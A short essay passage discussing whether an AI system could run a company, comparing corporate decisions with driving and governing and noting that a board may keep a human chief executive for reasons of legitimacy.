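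An AI executive does not fit neatly on either side of Amodei's distinction. Running the pump maker differs from governing a society because its shareholders can sell and most of its customers can go elsewhere. It also differs from driving, because safety agencies can count crashes over millions of miles, while the pump maker may buy only one rival in a decade. There may never be enough data to justify handing its largest decisions to an AI. Its routine decisions about prices and inventory orders are much more like driving.

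Amodei also wrote that no gain in efficiency or security justified giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". A board could take the same view of its company and keep a human chief executive even if an AI system would probably produce higher profits. The business judgment rule would probably protect that choice.
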